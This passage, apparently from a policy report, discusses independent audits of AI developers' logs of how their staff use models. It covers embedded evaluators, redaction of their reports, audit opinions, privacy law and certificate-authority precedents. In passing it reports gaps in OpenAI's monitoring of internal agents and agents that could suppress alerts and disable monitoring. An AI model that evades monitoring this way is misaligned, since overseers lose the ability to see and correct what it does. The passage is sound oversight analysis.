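The AICPA has also tightened peer review, telling reviewers in May 2026 that looking at a single SOC 2 engagement is often not enough. If a reviewer sees warning signs such as implausibly short timelines, the review team may compare about five engagements from different partners, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably conclude that the engagements did not follow the standards, and the firm may have to submit later work to an outside reviewer. Starting June 1, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early in the process.

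Peer review would be less useful for usage records, because there would be no similar reports to compare with the first examination. A peer reviewer could still ask whether the tests followed the developer's own access paths, but would need to know a good deal about AI systems to judge the answer.

The developer's independent directors can do more to reduce the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor. They can appoint the auditor, approve the fee and agree on a term of several years, so that management cannot replace the firm after a bad result. The company would still pay, but the people approving the fee would not be those whose sessions the auditor reads.

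### Faculty's work at Anthropic

Outside evaluators have started working inside AI developers, which raises the same questions about payment and access. Anthropic's first such partner is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, so that evaluators could speak to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

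Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. In a public letter signed on the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers argued that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers and should accept no payment that depends on their findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

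Accenture has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two set up the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude, according to Anthropic (2025). An accounting firm with a joint business like this would at least have to treat it as a threat to its independence, and might have to refuse an attestation engagement.

Anthropic said that in the long term, funding should come from pooled or government sources. The partnership is not exclusive, and Anthropic has discussed evaluations that METR would pay for itself. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, doubt that METR is independent, pointing to its links with people who invest in Anthropic or work there. According to METR, neither AI companies nor their executives fund it.

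### OpenAI's outside assessors

The four agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026, partly to meet its commitments under the White House accord, give narrower access than Anthropic described, and they differ from one another.

| Assessor | Work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | A team of six for four months, on whether models try to subvert their developer | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names |
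| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | No public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal activity during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

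OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavorable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI also approves research team members in many cases. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that these terms fall well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. He notes that the assessors cannot read the company's Slack messages, and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. An examination of usage records would check one of those practices.

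METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had already tested deeper access. From July 21 to August 11, each sent one researcher to stress-test OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They were escorted and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reported on October 22 that they found gaps in the monitoring and estimated that only 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more capable models was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this.

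### Who controls what evaluators publish

OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, and the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information and could not independently disclose the redacted material.

The terms on which developers can review or redact an assessor's report have varied between assessments. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of it. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its work on Claude Opus 5.5, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed four developers, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except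 where the report noted it. That statement is the most useful of these to readers, who otherwise can't tell a minor redaction from a serious one.

In October, Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. In the report, carried by The Indian Express, Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had previously worked with control their methods and conclusions and decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over full reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

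Evaluators may also soften their own reports. After investigating the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected how they drafted and redacted their report. Accountants face similar pressure when they want to keep a client, but their standards specify what an opinion must contain, and a client cannot redact a qualification and still present the report as the auditor's.

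### Combining evaluators with an accounting firm

| Question about staff use | Embedded evaluators | Accounting firm |
|---|---|---|
| Can a skilled insider get around the log? | Well placed to find out, if the scope includes it | Needs specialists |
| Does every request at the model servers have a log entry? | Able to check, but outside the four OpenAI agreements | Well placed, since comparing two sets of records is ordinary audit work |
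| Does a transcript show serious misuse? | Well placed, especially for technical sessions | Needs specialists |
| Did reviewers act on time, and did the right people approve changes? | Possible, but not their usual work | Well placed |
| Does the list of executives leave anyone out? | Unlikely to see personnel and payment records | Well placed |

Evaluators can miss things when the developer supplies incomplete data. During the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after pointing out gaps. They also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as having significantly worse judgment than human researchers. An accountant would have checked the transcripts against an independent count before analyzing them, but that check would not have helped interpret them.

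The simplest combination is for the accounting firm to hire evaluators as its specialists. They would judge difficult sessions, try to bypass the log, and report to the accountant without the developer editing their findings. The firm would have to reject any evaluator that had a joint business with the developer, like Accenture's, or a contract that let the developer control its results.

A developer could also keep the two engagements separate and give the accountant the evaluators' full report. The accountant could then test whether the company had fixed each problem and whether the fix kept working for the next six months. That would have been useful after the OpenAI pilot, where nobody outside the company checked the fixes. Neither combination would reach the highest AI Assurance Levels.

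### Which tests need the text

The auditor can do much of the work without reading what anyone wrote to a model. They can match request numbers and check review dates without opening a session, and a script can check stored sessions against their saved hashes without showing anyone the text.

The auditor needs to read the text of executives' sessions, and of sessions used to judge whether reviewers made good decisions. The safest arrangement is probably the one METR and Redwood used, in which the auditor reads on the developer's premises and devices. The auditor's files could then hold each session's identifier and hash, along with the auditor's notes. If a peer reviewer later needed to see a session, the developer would retrieve it and the reviewer could use the hash to check that the text had not changed. An escort is reasonable while the auditor reads, but not while the auditor interviews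 an engineer about pressure from managers.

Masking can reduce what the auditor sees. Software would replace each name with a code, such as "Person 14", and use the same code throughout so that a specialist could follow one person's sessions for a week. Masking can also hide evidence. For example, a request to keep a project from the board might look harmless if the software replaced "the board" with a code. The auditor should choose some masked sessions and compare them with the originals.

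For the rest of the log, the auditor can write the queries and have one of the developer's engineers run them. But a query for sessions that nobody reviewed within 30 days might return nothing because, for example, the engineer ran it on a copy of the log that left out 12 executives' accounts. To catch this, the auditor can first compare the number of entries with the servers' count, and check that the query finds test sessions planted in several accounts, including an executive's. It is better still for the auditor to run the queries directly, with read-only access to the log.

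### Trade secrets and legal privilege

Developers worry that outsiders will carry secrets to rivals. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion for embedded evaluators include having the developer's employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. If the second measure applied to whole accounting firms, it could rule out most of the large ones, which often audit competitors. Applying it to each member of the team instead would protect the secrets nearly as well.

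Someone familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information labs most want to protect can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. The overlap should be smaller for usage records, because an auditor can report, for example, that 14 sessions had no review decision without revealing what they were about.

Sessions that contain legal advice need a different approach because, in the United States, a company that shows its lawyers' confidential advice to an outsider, even its auditor, generally loses attorney-client privilege over it. The protection for documents prepared for litigation is stronger. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), a federal appeals court held that Dow Chemical had not waived that protection by sharing such documents with its auditor. A court may not treat a chat with a model the same way. The outside lawyer who reviews these sessions can give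 the auditor a decision on each, while the auditor checks the number of sessions, their dates and the lawyer's independence from management.

### Employee privacy in California and the European Union

California's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, has applied in full to employees' personal information since January 2023. A developer covered by the act must tell staff what it collects and why, and staff can ask to see, correct or delete their data, subject to exceptions. The notice to staff should say that outside auditors may read sessions. The developer's lawyers should decide in advance how to answer an executive who asks the company to delete sessions.

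The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for processing personal data. Regulators seldom accept employees' consent as a basis, because staff may feel unable to refuse, so a developer would more likely rely on its legitimate interests. It would then have to show that the monitoring is necessary and no more intrusive than it must be. Giving an auditor a sample with names masked is easier to justify than giving them the whole log. National law can add steps. In Germany, for example, a works council normally has a say over systems that can monitor employees.

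Letting a US team read European records, even remotely, can also count as a transfer of data abroad, which has its own rules. Having a European team read them on site would avoid most of this problem. If a regulator objected to keeping full text for two years, the developer would need to set a shorter period for its European staff and include it in the criteria before the examination started.

### When limited access limits the opinion

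An auditor can accept a restriction on access to records if other evidence supports the same conclusion. If not, the auditor has too little evidence for an unqualified opinion, which is called a scope limitation. The auditor then qualifies the opinion, declines to give one or withdraws from the engagement, depending on how much the missing evidence could matter.

| Restriction | Likely effect |
|---|---|
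| The auditor reads only on site and takes no copies | None, if the developer keeps the records available |
| An outside lawyer reads 40 of 3,000 executive sessions | None, if the auditor can test the lawyer's work and the number is plausible |
| The developer withholds European staff's text but provides all other fields | None for whether the log is complete; a qualification if the opinion covers the quality of all reviews |
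| The developer refuses access to the model servers' own request counts | No opinion on the completeness of the records, unless another independent source exists |
| Management chooses which executives' sessions the auditor may read | No opinion on executives' use, and probably withdrawal |

The last two limits are more serious because the developer imposes them on the evidence that would expose concealment. An auditor would have to ask why the developer imposed them, and whether to trust the rest of what management has provided. If management handed over missing records only after the auditor found the gap, the auditor should extend the tests to other records from the same source.

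The developer and the auditor should agree on access before the engagement begins, including the auditor's right to see the independent records and to speak to staff privately. The contract should also let the auditor's report describe every restriction. Apollo has a similar right to explain how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions. An accountant without such a right should decline the engagement.

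## The opinion, its readers and the laws that could require it

After testing, the auditor forms an opinion from the results, and the developer decides who may read it. No developer appears to be legally required to have its usage records examined, so who reads the report also depends on who can persuade or compel a developer to commission one.

### Four kinds of opinion

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Example |
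|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | The subject matter meets the criteria in all material respects | Every access path is logged, and a few reviews were a day late |
| Qualified | A material problem, or a material gap in the evidence, affects one part of the subject matter | One research tool produced no records |
| Adverse | Material problems are so widespread that a qualification would mislead readers | No unreleased model has a log |
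| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence, and the gap could affect much of the subject matter | The developer withheld the model servers' request counts |

The choice between a qualified and an adverse opinion depends on whether the problem is "pervasive". Under AT-C 205, a problem is pervasive if it is not confined to particular parts of the subject matter, affects a substantial proportion of it, or is fundamental to readers' understanding.

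When auditors find a material problem, they must give their opinion on the subject matter and not on management's assertion, even if the assertion admits the problem. Suppose management asserts that its controls worked "except that one tool went unlogged for five months". Without this rule, the auditor could truthfully report that the assertion was fairly stated, and a hurried reader would mistake that for a favorable opinion.

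Developers may prefer a disclaimer to an adverse opinion because a disclaimer sounds like a technical difficulty, so a developer that expects bad results has some reason to withhold evidence. The auditor should describe any material problems already found, even when disclaiming an opinion on the rest.

### Materiality when the subject is not money

Auditors of financial statements often start from a percentage of profit or revenue when deciding how large an error must be to matter. Usage records have no equivalent figure. Under the attestation standards, a problem is material if there is a substantial likelihood that it would influence the judgment of the report's intended users. The auditor weighs both its size and its nature.

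Losing 6,000 entries from a chat tool after a network fault would probably influence nobody, but losing 6,000 requests to a helpful-only model might worry every director. The auditor would also want to know how long the problem lasted, whether an executive was involved, whether someone caused it deliberately, and whether another system kept a copy of the missing records.

Among the opinion's readers, a business customer may care only about staff who can see its data, while a director may care most about the chief executive. The auditor should agree with the independent directors at the start on which failures will be material at any size. These should include an unlogged path to an unreleased model and any exemption for an executive. Without that agreement, the auditor will have to settle materiality after the problems are known, while management argues that each one is small.

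### One unlogged path and two late reviews

Larkfield, an invented AI developer, adopts the ten draft criteria and asserts that its controls met them from January 1 to June 30, 2027. Its model servers handled 800 million internal requests in that period. The auditor compares the servers' counts with the log and finds a research tool missing from Larkfield's inventory. Starting on February 3, eleven researchers used it to send 6,000 requests to a helpful-only model, and the tool created no usage records.

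The auditor also finds that the directors' reviewer finished reading two executives' 90 January sessions on June 2, three months after the March 2 deadline. The reviewer had been on leave, and nobody had arranged cover. The monitoring software had scanned all 90 sessions when they took place and raised no alerts.

The opinion should be qualified because of the research tool. The 6,000 requests are only 0.00075% of the total, but the problem is material because the criteria require a record of every use and the tool gave access to the kind of model that readers worry about most.

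The problem does not appear pervasive. The auditor compared the inventory with the storage, permission and invoice records and found no other missing paths. The tool accounted for 1.5% of the 400,000 requests that Larkfield's staff sent to helpful-only models during the period and, according to sign-in records, only the 11 researchers used it.

A qualified opinion on Larkfield is more accurate than an adverse one, provided it states plainly what kind of model the tool reached and for how long. An adverse opinion would mean that the controls as a whole had failed, when the evidence is that they worked on every other path. There is still a good argument for an adverse opinion, because readers mainly want to know whether anyone could use a dangerous model unseen. At Larkfield 11 people could do so for almost five months, and nobody can now find out what most of them asked.

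The late reviews would probably not affect the opinion by themselves, because the reviewer eventually read the sessions, the software had already checked them, and the personnel records support the explanation. The auditor should still list the late reviews among the test results, because a three-month delay in reviewing executives' sessions is a serious weakness if it recurs.

| If the facts were different | Likely opinion |
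|---|---|
| Larkfield replaced the tool with a logged one in May, and the engagement covered only the controls in place on June 30 | Unmodified |
| The engagement covered the records, not the controls, and Larkfield restored all 6,000 from full copies on the servers | Possibly unmodified, if the auditor could test the copies |
| Staff sent only 8,000 requests to helpful-only models, so the tool accounted for 75% of them | Adverse |
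| The auditor found four more unlisted tools | Adverse, because the inventory was unreliable |
| One of the two executives had told the reviewer to wait | Qualified for the reviews as well, or withdrawal if the auditor could no longer trust management |
| One of the two executives had used the research tool | Probably adverse |

Larkfield's management might see a draft of the qualified opinion and ask the auditor to leave the research cluster out of the engagement. AT-C 105 allows an auditor to accept a change in the terms only with reasonable justification, which does not include avoiding a bad result.

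### Restricted and general-use reports

A restricted-use report contains a paragraph naming its intended users and warning that nobody else should use it. The auditor must include this paragraph if only certain people can see or properly understand the criteria. The warning does not stop anyone from passing the report on, so companies usually add a confidentiality agreement. A general-use report has no such paragraph, and a company can publish it.

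A developer that publishes its criteria could have both. The board and perhaps a regulator would receive a long, restricted report with the inventory of access paths, the tests and every deviation. The public would get a short one with the same opinion. For Larkfield, the main part of the short report might read:

> We examined whether Larkfield's controls over usage records met the criteria on its website from January 1 to June 30, 2027. The criteria cover use of all its frontier models, released or not, by staff, executives, contractors and agents. From February 3, a research tool that created no usage records let 11 employees send about 6,000 requests to a model without safety restrictions. In our opinion, except for this matter, Larkfield's controls met the criteria in all material respects. We give no opinion on whether any use was proper.

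A complete report would also name the standards the auditor followed, state that the auditor is independent, describe the limits of any examination of controls, and include a date and signature. None of this would reveal a trade secret or help an attacker, once Larkfield had closed the gap.

Larkfield could still publish a press release that mentions an "independent examination" and leaves out the exception, so the contract should require Larkfield to link to the full public report whenever it mentions the result. The accountant would at least control the wording of the opinion, whereas developers have negotiated the right to redact or approve some embedded evaluators' reports.

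### Checking a report before relying on it

Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, the audit firm that certified Anthropic's AI management system, so she has a commercial interest in demand for good audits. She argues that customers may mistake narrow findings for a broad endorsement of a system (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). They need to know who did the work, whether those people had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they excluded.

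| Part of the report | What to look for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Unreleased and helpful-only models, executives, and direct access to the weights | "Our AI products" or "approved tools" |
| Period | At least six months, ending recently | A single date, or a gap since the previous report |
| Criteria | A published list that requires a record of every use | "Company policy", with no copy attached |
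| Exceptions | The paragraph that explains any qualification, and the deviations in the tests | A summary that omits the opinion |

Readers can easily overlook the period a report covers. A report on a period ending January 31, 2026, would not cover a model that a developer's staff began using on February 24, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Mythos Preview. Readers should compare the end of the period with the dates when the company began using its newest models.

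Readers should also check that the document is an examination report, because a list of findings from agreed-upon procedures may look similar.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It commits each company to four layers of oversight. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. The companies agree to monitor their models during training and deployment, and to ensure that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the controls work, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" also assesses them. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

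The first layer covers what models do, and the quoted text doesn't mention what staff do with them. A company could meet it by monitoring its agents very well while keeping no record of its executives' sessions. An examination of usage records would count toward the third layer only if the company treated its usage log as one of the controls. The fourth layer is more useful because it gives the auditor an independent committee to report to, though the accord does not guarantee the public a copy of the report.

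The accord also sets no common standard for the assessments. It does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Desai mainly criticizes the accord for not defining who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors, which it counts toward the accord, do not cover staff use.

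The law firm Crowell & Moring describes the AI Responsibility Accord as a single page of voluntary commitments and notes that the president called the approach "self-policing" (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). But the signatories agreed that governments might later have reason to "codify these steps" in law.

### California's three laws

California has more law on the subject than any other state, but none of it requires an examination of usage records. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers developers with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires them to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they assess and manage any "catastrophic risk" that arises when they use their own frontier models internally. They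 must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out much of what a malicious insider might do. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee's use of a model to help make a biological weapon could meet the definition, but directing a model in a cyberattack probably would not, because the clause on cyberattacks covers only conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". An executive's use of a model to plan a takeover of the company would also fall outside it. The act deals with staff more directly in its rule on unreleased weights, which requires the framework to describe protection from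 "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

The framework must describe the company's approach to "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". A company could comply by describing a modest approach, since the act does not require it to hire third parties.

Still, SB 53 could make a voluntary promise enforceable. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework committed the developer to a yearly examination of its usage records, skipping a year could be a violation. The developer could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

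SB 53 also protects some people who might report a problem with the log. Its special protections cover employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An infrastructure engineer whom an executive tells to switch off logging may not qualify, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

In September 2026 California added two laws on auditors. One of them, AB 1405, requires anyone who performs a "covered AI audit" to register with the state from January 1, 2029. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines this as an audit of controls "necessary for compliance with state law". A voluntary examination of usage records would normally fall outside that definition, but it might be covered if the developer had written it into its SB 53 framework, because state law requires the developer to follow the framework.

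AB 1405's rules on audit reports resemble good attestation practice. The report must describe the audit's limits, including any "material gaps in the evidence, information, systems, or access available". Licensed accountants satisfy the report rules if their report addresses the required subject matter and they follow professional standards, including the AICPA's attestation standards. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law does not require the company to publish it or send it to the state.

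Legislators weakened one of the bill's independence rules before passing it. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit. The Business Software Alliance (2025), a software industry group, had opposed the bill in an August 2025 letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

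The other law, SB 813, creates a state designation for independent verification organizations, expert bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework", and no developer has to hire one of these organizations. A developer can pay the organization that assesses it, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Each organization reports yearly to the state on its methods and funding, but not on what it found at a developer. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

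The most useful part of SB 813 may be its working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The state has until January 1, 2028, to develop its criteria for designating these organizations. A working group could also draft common criteria for usage records.

### Illinois, New York and the European Union

Illinois's SB 315 comes closer to a compulsory audit, with audits starting in 2028. If auditors have to test whether a developer follows its published safety framework, they will check records of staff use only where the framework promises them. A developer that wanted a favorable result would then have a reason to promise less.

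New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York agreed to bring the act close to SB 53, so it probably covers staff use to a similar extent. The act does not create a general duty to hire an independent auditor.

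The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Its safety and security chapter covers insider threats, with measures such as background checks on people who can reach unreleased weights. It also calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases, but they evaluate models, not records of staff use. The results go mainly to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may get a summary.

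How the AI Act applies to purely internal models is less clear. Most of its duties begin when a company places a model on the EU market. A recital excuses some models that companies use only for internal processes, but adds that models with "systemic risk", the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A developer could argue that a model it never released in Europe falls outside the act. A separate EU law requires independent audits of the largest online platforms.

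### Boards, contracts and courts

A board of directors could require an examination as soon as next month. Its resolution would adopt the criteria, give a committee of independent directors the power to appoint the auditor, and order management to open the records to the auditor. The accord's signatories should already have such a committee. Directors could enforce the resolution by dismissing an executive who obstructed the work. But a later board, or the same one under pressure from the chief executive, could repeal it. A rule in the company's charter would be harder to change, especially if amendments needed shareholder approval.

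Investors could make the examination a condition of a financing round. Large customers could require it in their contracts, then cancel or seek damages if the report did not arrive. Few customers would insist on coverage of unreleased models, since most worry about their own data. Governments are the most likely exception, because they have reason to fear that a supplier's executives might misuse a powerful model. A US government contract would also increase the penalty for lying, because a company that makes a knowingly false claim for federal payment can owe three times the government's losses.

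A court or a settlement could impose an examination on a developer that refused one. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and created a public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state is asking for injunctions, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 for each violation it proves. The allegations have not yet been proved.

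Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. These would be controls on models, so a judge who granted everything the state wants might still not require a log of what executives do. But part of the complaint bears on records. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A usage log that such agents could reach would be vulnerable too. A settlement could therefore reasonably include an outside examination of logging, and the parties could extend it to logs of staff use at little extra cost.

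California has negotiated terms with OpenAI before. When Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico report in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of AI developers, which Tom's Guide mentions, could also lead to a settlement.

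The California suit also shows that voluntary statements can have legal consequences, since Bonta alleges that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. A developer that announced "we log all staff use of our models" would take a similar risk if the statement were false. An examination is one way the developer could discover the error before a prosecutor did.

### Who could enforce each route

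| Route | Who could enforce it | Main remedy | Does it reach staff use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody directly | Criticism, or a lawsuit if public claims prove deceptive | Only if the company includes usage logs among its controls |
| California SB 53 | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | Partly; fully only if the framework promises it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Presumably the state's attorney general | Depends on the act's penalties | Depends on what the audits must cover |
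| New York RAISE Act | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Probably about as much as SB 53 |
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | The European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Partly, through measures on insider threats |
| Board resolution | The directors | Dismissal of executives | Yes, if the resolution covers it |
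| Investor or customer contract | The other party | Damages, or an end to the contract | Yes, if the parties agree on it |
| Court order or settlement | The authority that obtained it, through the court | Penalties for breaking the order | Yes, if its terms do |

SB 813 and AB 1405 are not in the table because they regulate auditors and verifiers. Under AB 1405, a state agency can punish a bad auditor without any effect on the developer.

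A board resolution is the quickest way to require an attestation, but its enforcers may depend on the executives whose model use the auditor examines. A settlement has much stronger enforcement, though it usually comes after something has gone wrong and binds only one company. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, complained that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If he is right that the problem is common, a rule for all large developers would be fairer than a settlement with one.

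### Proposals for a compulsory examination

No legislature or regulator appears to have proposed an examination aimed specifically at staff usage records. The closest published idea comes from Delaney and colleagues, who want developers to report confidentially to regulators on staff access and logging but do not ask for an accountant's opinion on those reports. Desai, writing about AI safety controls in general, wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on the quality of assessors' work. All of these would improve an examination of usage records.

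Legislators could add a sentence to a law like SB 53 requiring large developers to keep records of all internal use and to send a regulator an independent examination report each year. The regulator would receive a long version of the report, and the public a short one.

Cost is a likely objection. Desai warns that smaller firms will not be able to take part if assurance is too expensive. SB 53's thresholds would largely avoid that problem, since a company with more than $500 million in revenue can afford to hire an accountant. A more serious objection is that nobody has yet tested the criteria. If a statute fixed the details in 2027, developers might spend years meeting a definition of "access path" that no longer matched how their agents reached the models. The statute could instead set the goal and leave the criteria to a body that can revise them, as SB 813 does with its criteria for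 verifiers.

A legal duty to record everything employees type would also create a large store of private and commercially sensitive text, and staff might reasonably object. Legislators could address some of their objections by limiting who may open the records, as the draft criteria do for legal and personnel sessions. They would also have to decide whether prosecutors and litigants could demand the records. If employees expected their sessions to be used in court, they would have a stronger reason to avoid the logging.

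## How audits against special criteria have worked elsewhere

The best evidence on how examining usage records might work comes from industries whose auditors already use criteria written for that industry. Since the early 2000s, accountants have examined certificate authorities, the firms that vouch for websites' identity. The largest online platforms have published yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act since 2024.

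### The WebTrust criteria for certificate authorities

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate in which a certificate authority confirms that the site controls the bank's domain name. Browser makers keep lists of the authorities they trust. Almost any authority on a list can issue a certificate for any website, so one careless authority could help an impostor pose as the bank.

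The American and Canadian accounting institutes (AICPA and CICA) wrote the first audit criteria for certification authorities, starting with a draft, *WebTrust principles and criteria for certification authorities* (2000). The task force behind the 2011 version had four members, all from accounting firms (AICPA/CICA, *Trust Service Principles and Criteria for Certification Authorities*, 2011). Auditors can issue WebTrust reports under AT-C 205 or ISAE 3000 (CPA Canada, *Principles and criteria and practitioner guidance*), so a WebTrust report is the same kind of examination that an AI developer would buy.

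The criteria require an authority to log significant events in the handling of its keys and certificates, protect and archive the logs, and have authorized staff review them periodically. The CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers vote on industry standards, sets more detailed rules. They list the events to log, such as attempts to access the systems and changes to security settings, and require the log to include the time and a description of each event. For years, they also required a person to review system logs at least every 30 days.

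Certificate authorities once had to keep their logs for seven years. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC28* (2020) shortened the period, and the minimum is now two years. For records about a website's certificate, the two years start only when the certificate expires or the authority revokes it. An AI developer could similarly keep records of staff sessions until two years after it retires the model.

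Browser makers could force an authority to hire an auditor, which the accounting institutes could not do. During the 2000s, Microsoft and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, made an independent audit a condition of joining their lists, and yearly reports became standard. An authority that lost its place would have little left to sell. The CA/Browser Forum depends on the same pressure. According to its *Network and Certificate System Security Requirements* (2024), the Forum intends auditors to test its security rules as soon as a major browser makes them mandatory. At least one authority and one browser maker must vote for any new rule, so the audited firms cannot set the rules by themselves.

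### WoSign's backdated certificates

According to Google (2016), the security team at GitHub, a site where programmers store code, told Google on August 17, 2016, that the Chinese certificate authority WoSign had issued a certificate for one of GitHub's domains without permission. Google and Mozilla investigated in public with outside researchers and found many more violations.

The most serious problem was backdating. Certificate authorities had to stop issuing certificates that used SHA-1, an aging hash function, at the end of 2015. WoSign later admitted to backdating 64 of them, some deliberately and some because of software faults. WoSign had also bought StartCom, an Israeli authority, without disclosing the purchase. The Register (2016) reported that Mozilla suspected StartCom of backdating a certificate for Tyro, an Australian payments company. WoSign eventually admitted that StartCom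 had issued it improperly, with the approval of WoSign's chief executive.

WoSign's auditor was the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young (EY). Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* includes problems that were easy to find. The validity periods in WoSign's published policy did not match its certificates, and one certificate contained an advertisement in a field meant for verified customer information. Google noted that a competent auditor should have caught many of these problems. Backdating was harder to find, because an auditor who sampled certificates dated 2016 would never have drawn one with a false 2015 date. Backdating usage records would be much harder if an AI developer copied each record to a separate system within the hour.

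WoSign's own database was also incomplete, by accident. WoSign (2016) explained that it had added a second signing server in January 2015. Sometimes both servers signed a certificate for the same request a few seconds apart, and the second certificate overwrote the first in the database, although the customer had already installed the first. As a result, WoSign missed one certificate when it tried to upload them all to a public log. Censys, an outside service, had recorded the missing certificate while scanning websites.

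Mozilla (2016) decided to stop trusting new certificates from both firms and to stop accepting audits from EY Hong Kong. Google and Apple also withdrew trust. WoSign could apply again from June 1, 2017, with new root certificates, if it first completed a list of reforms. Mozilla's ban covered only EY Hong Kong, so EY's other offices could continue to audit certificate authorities.

### Symantec's test certificates and missing audits

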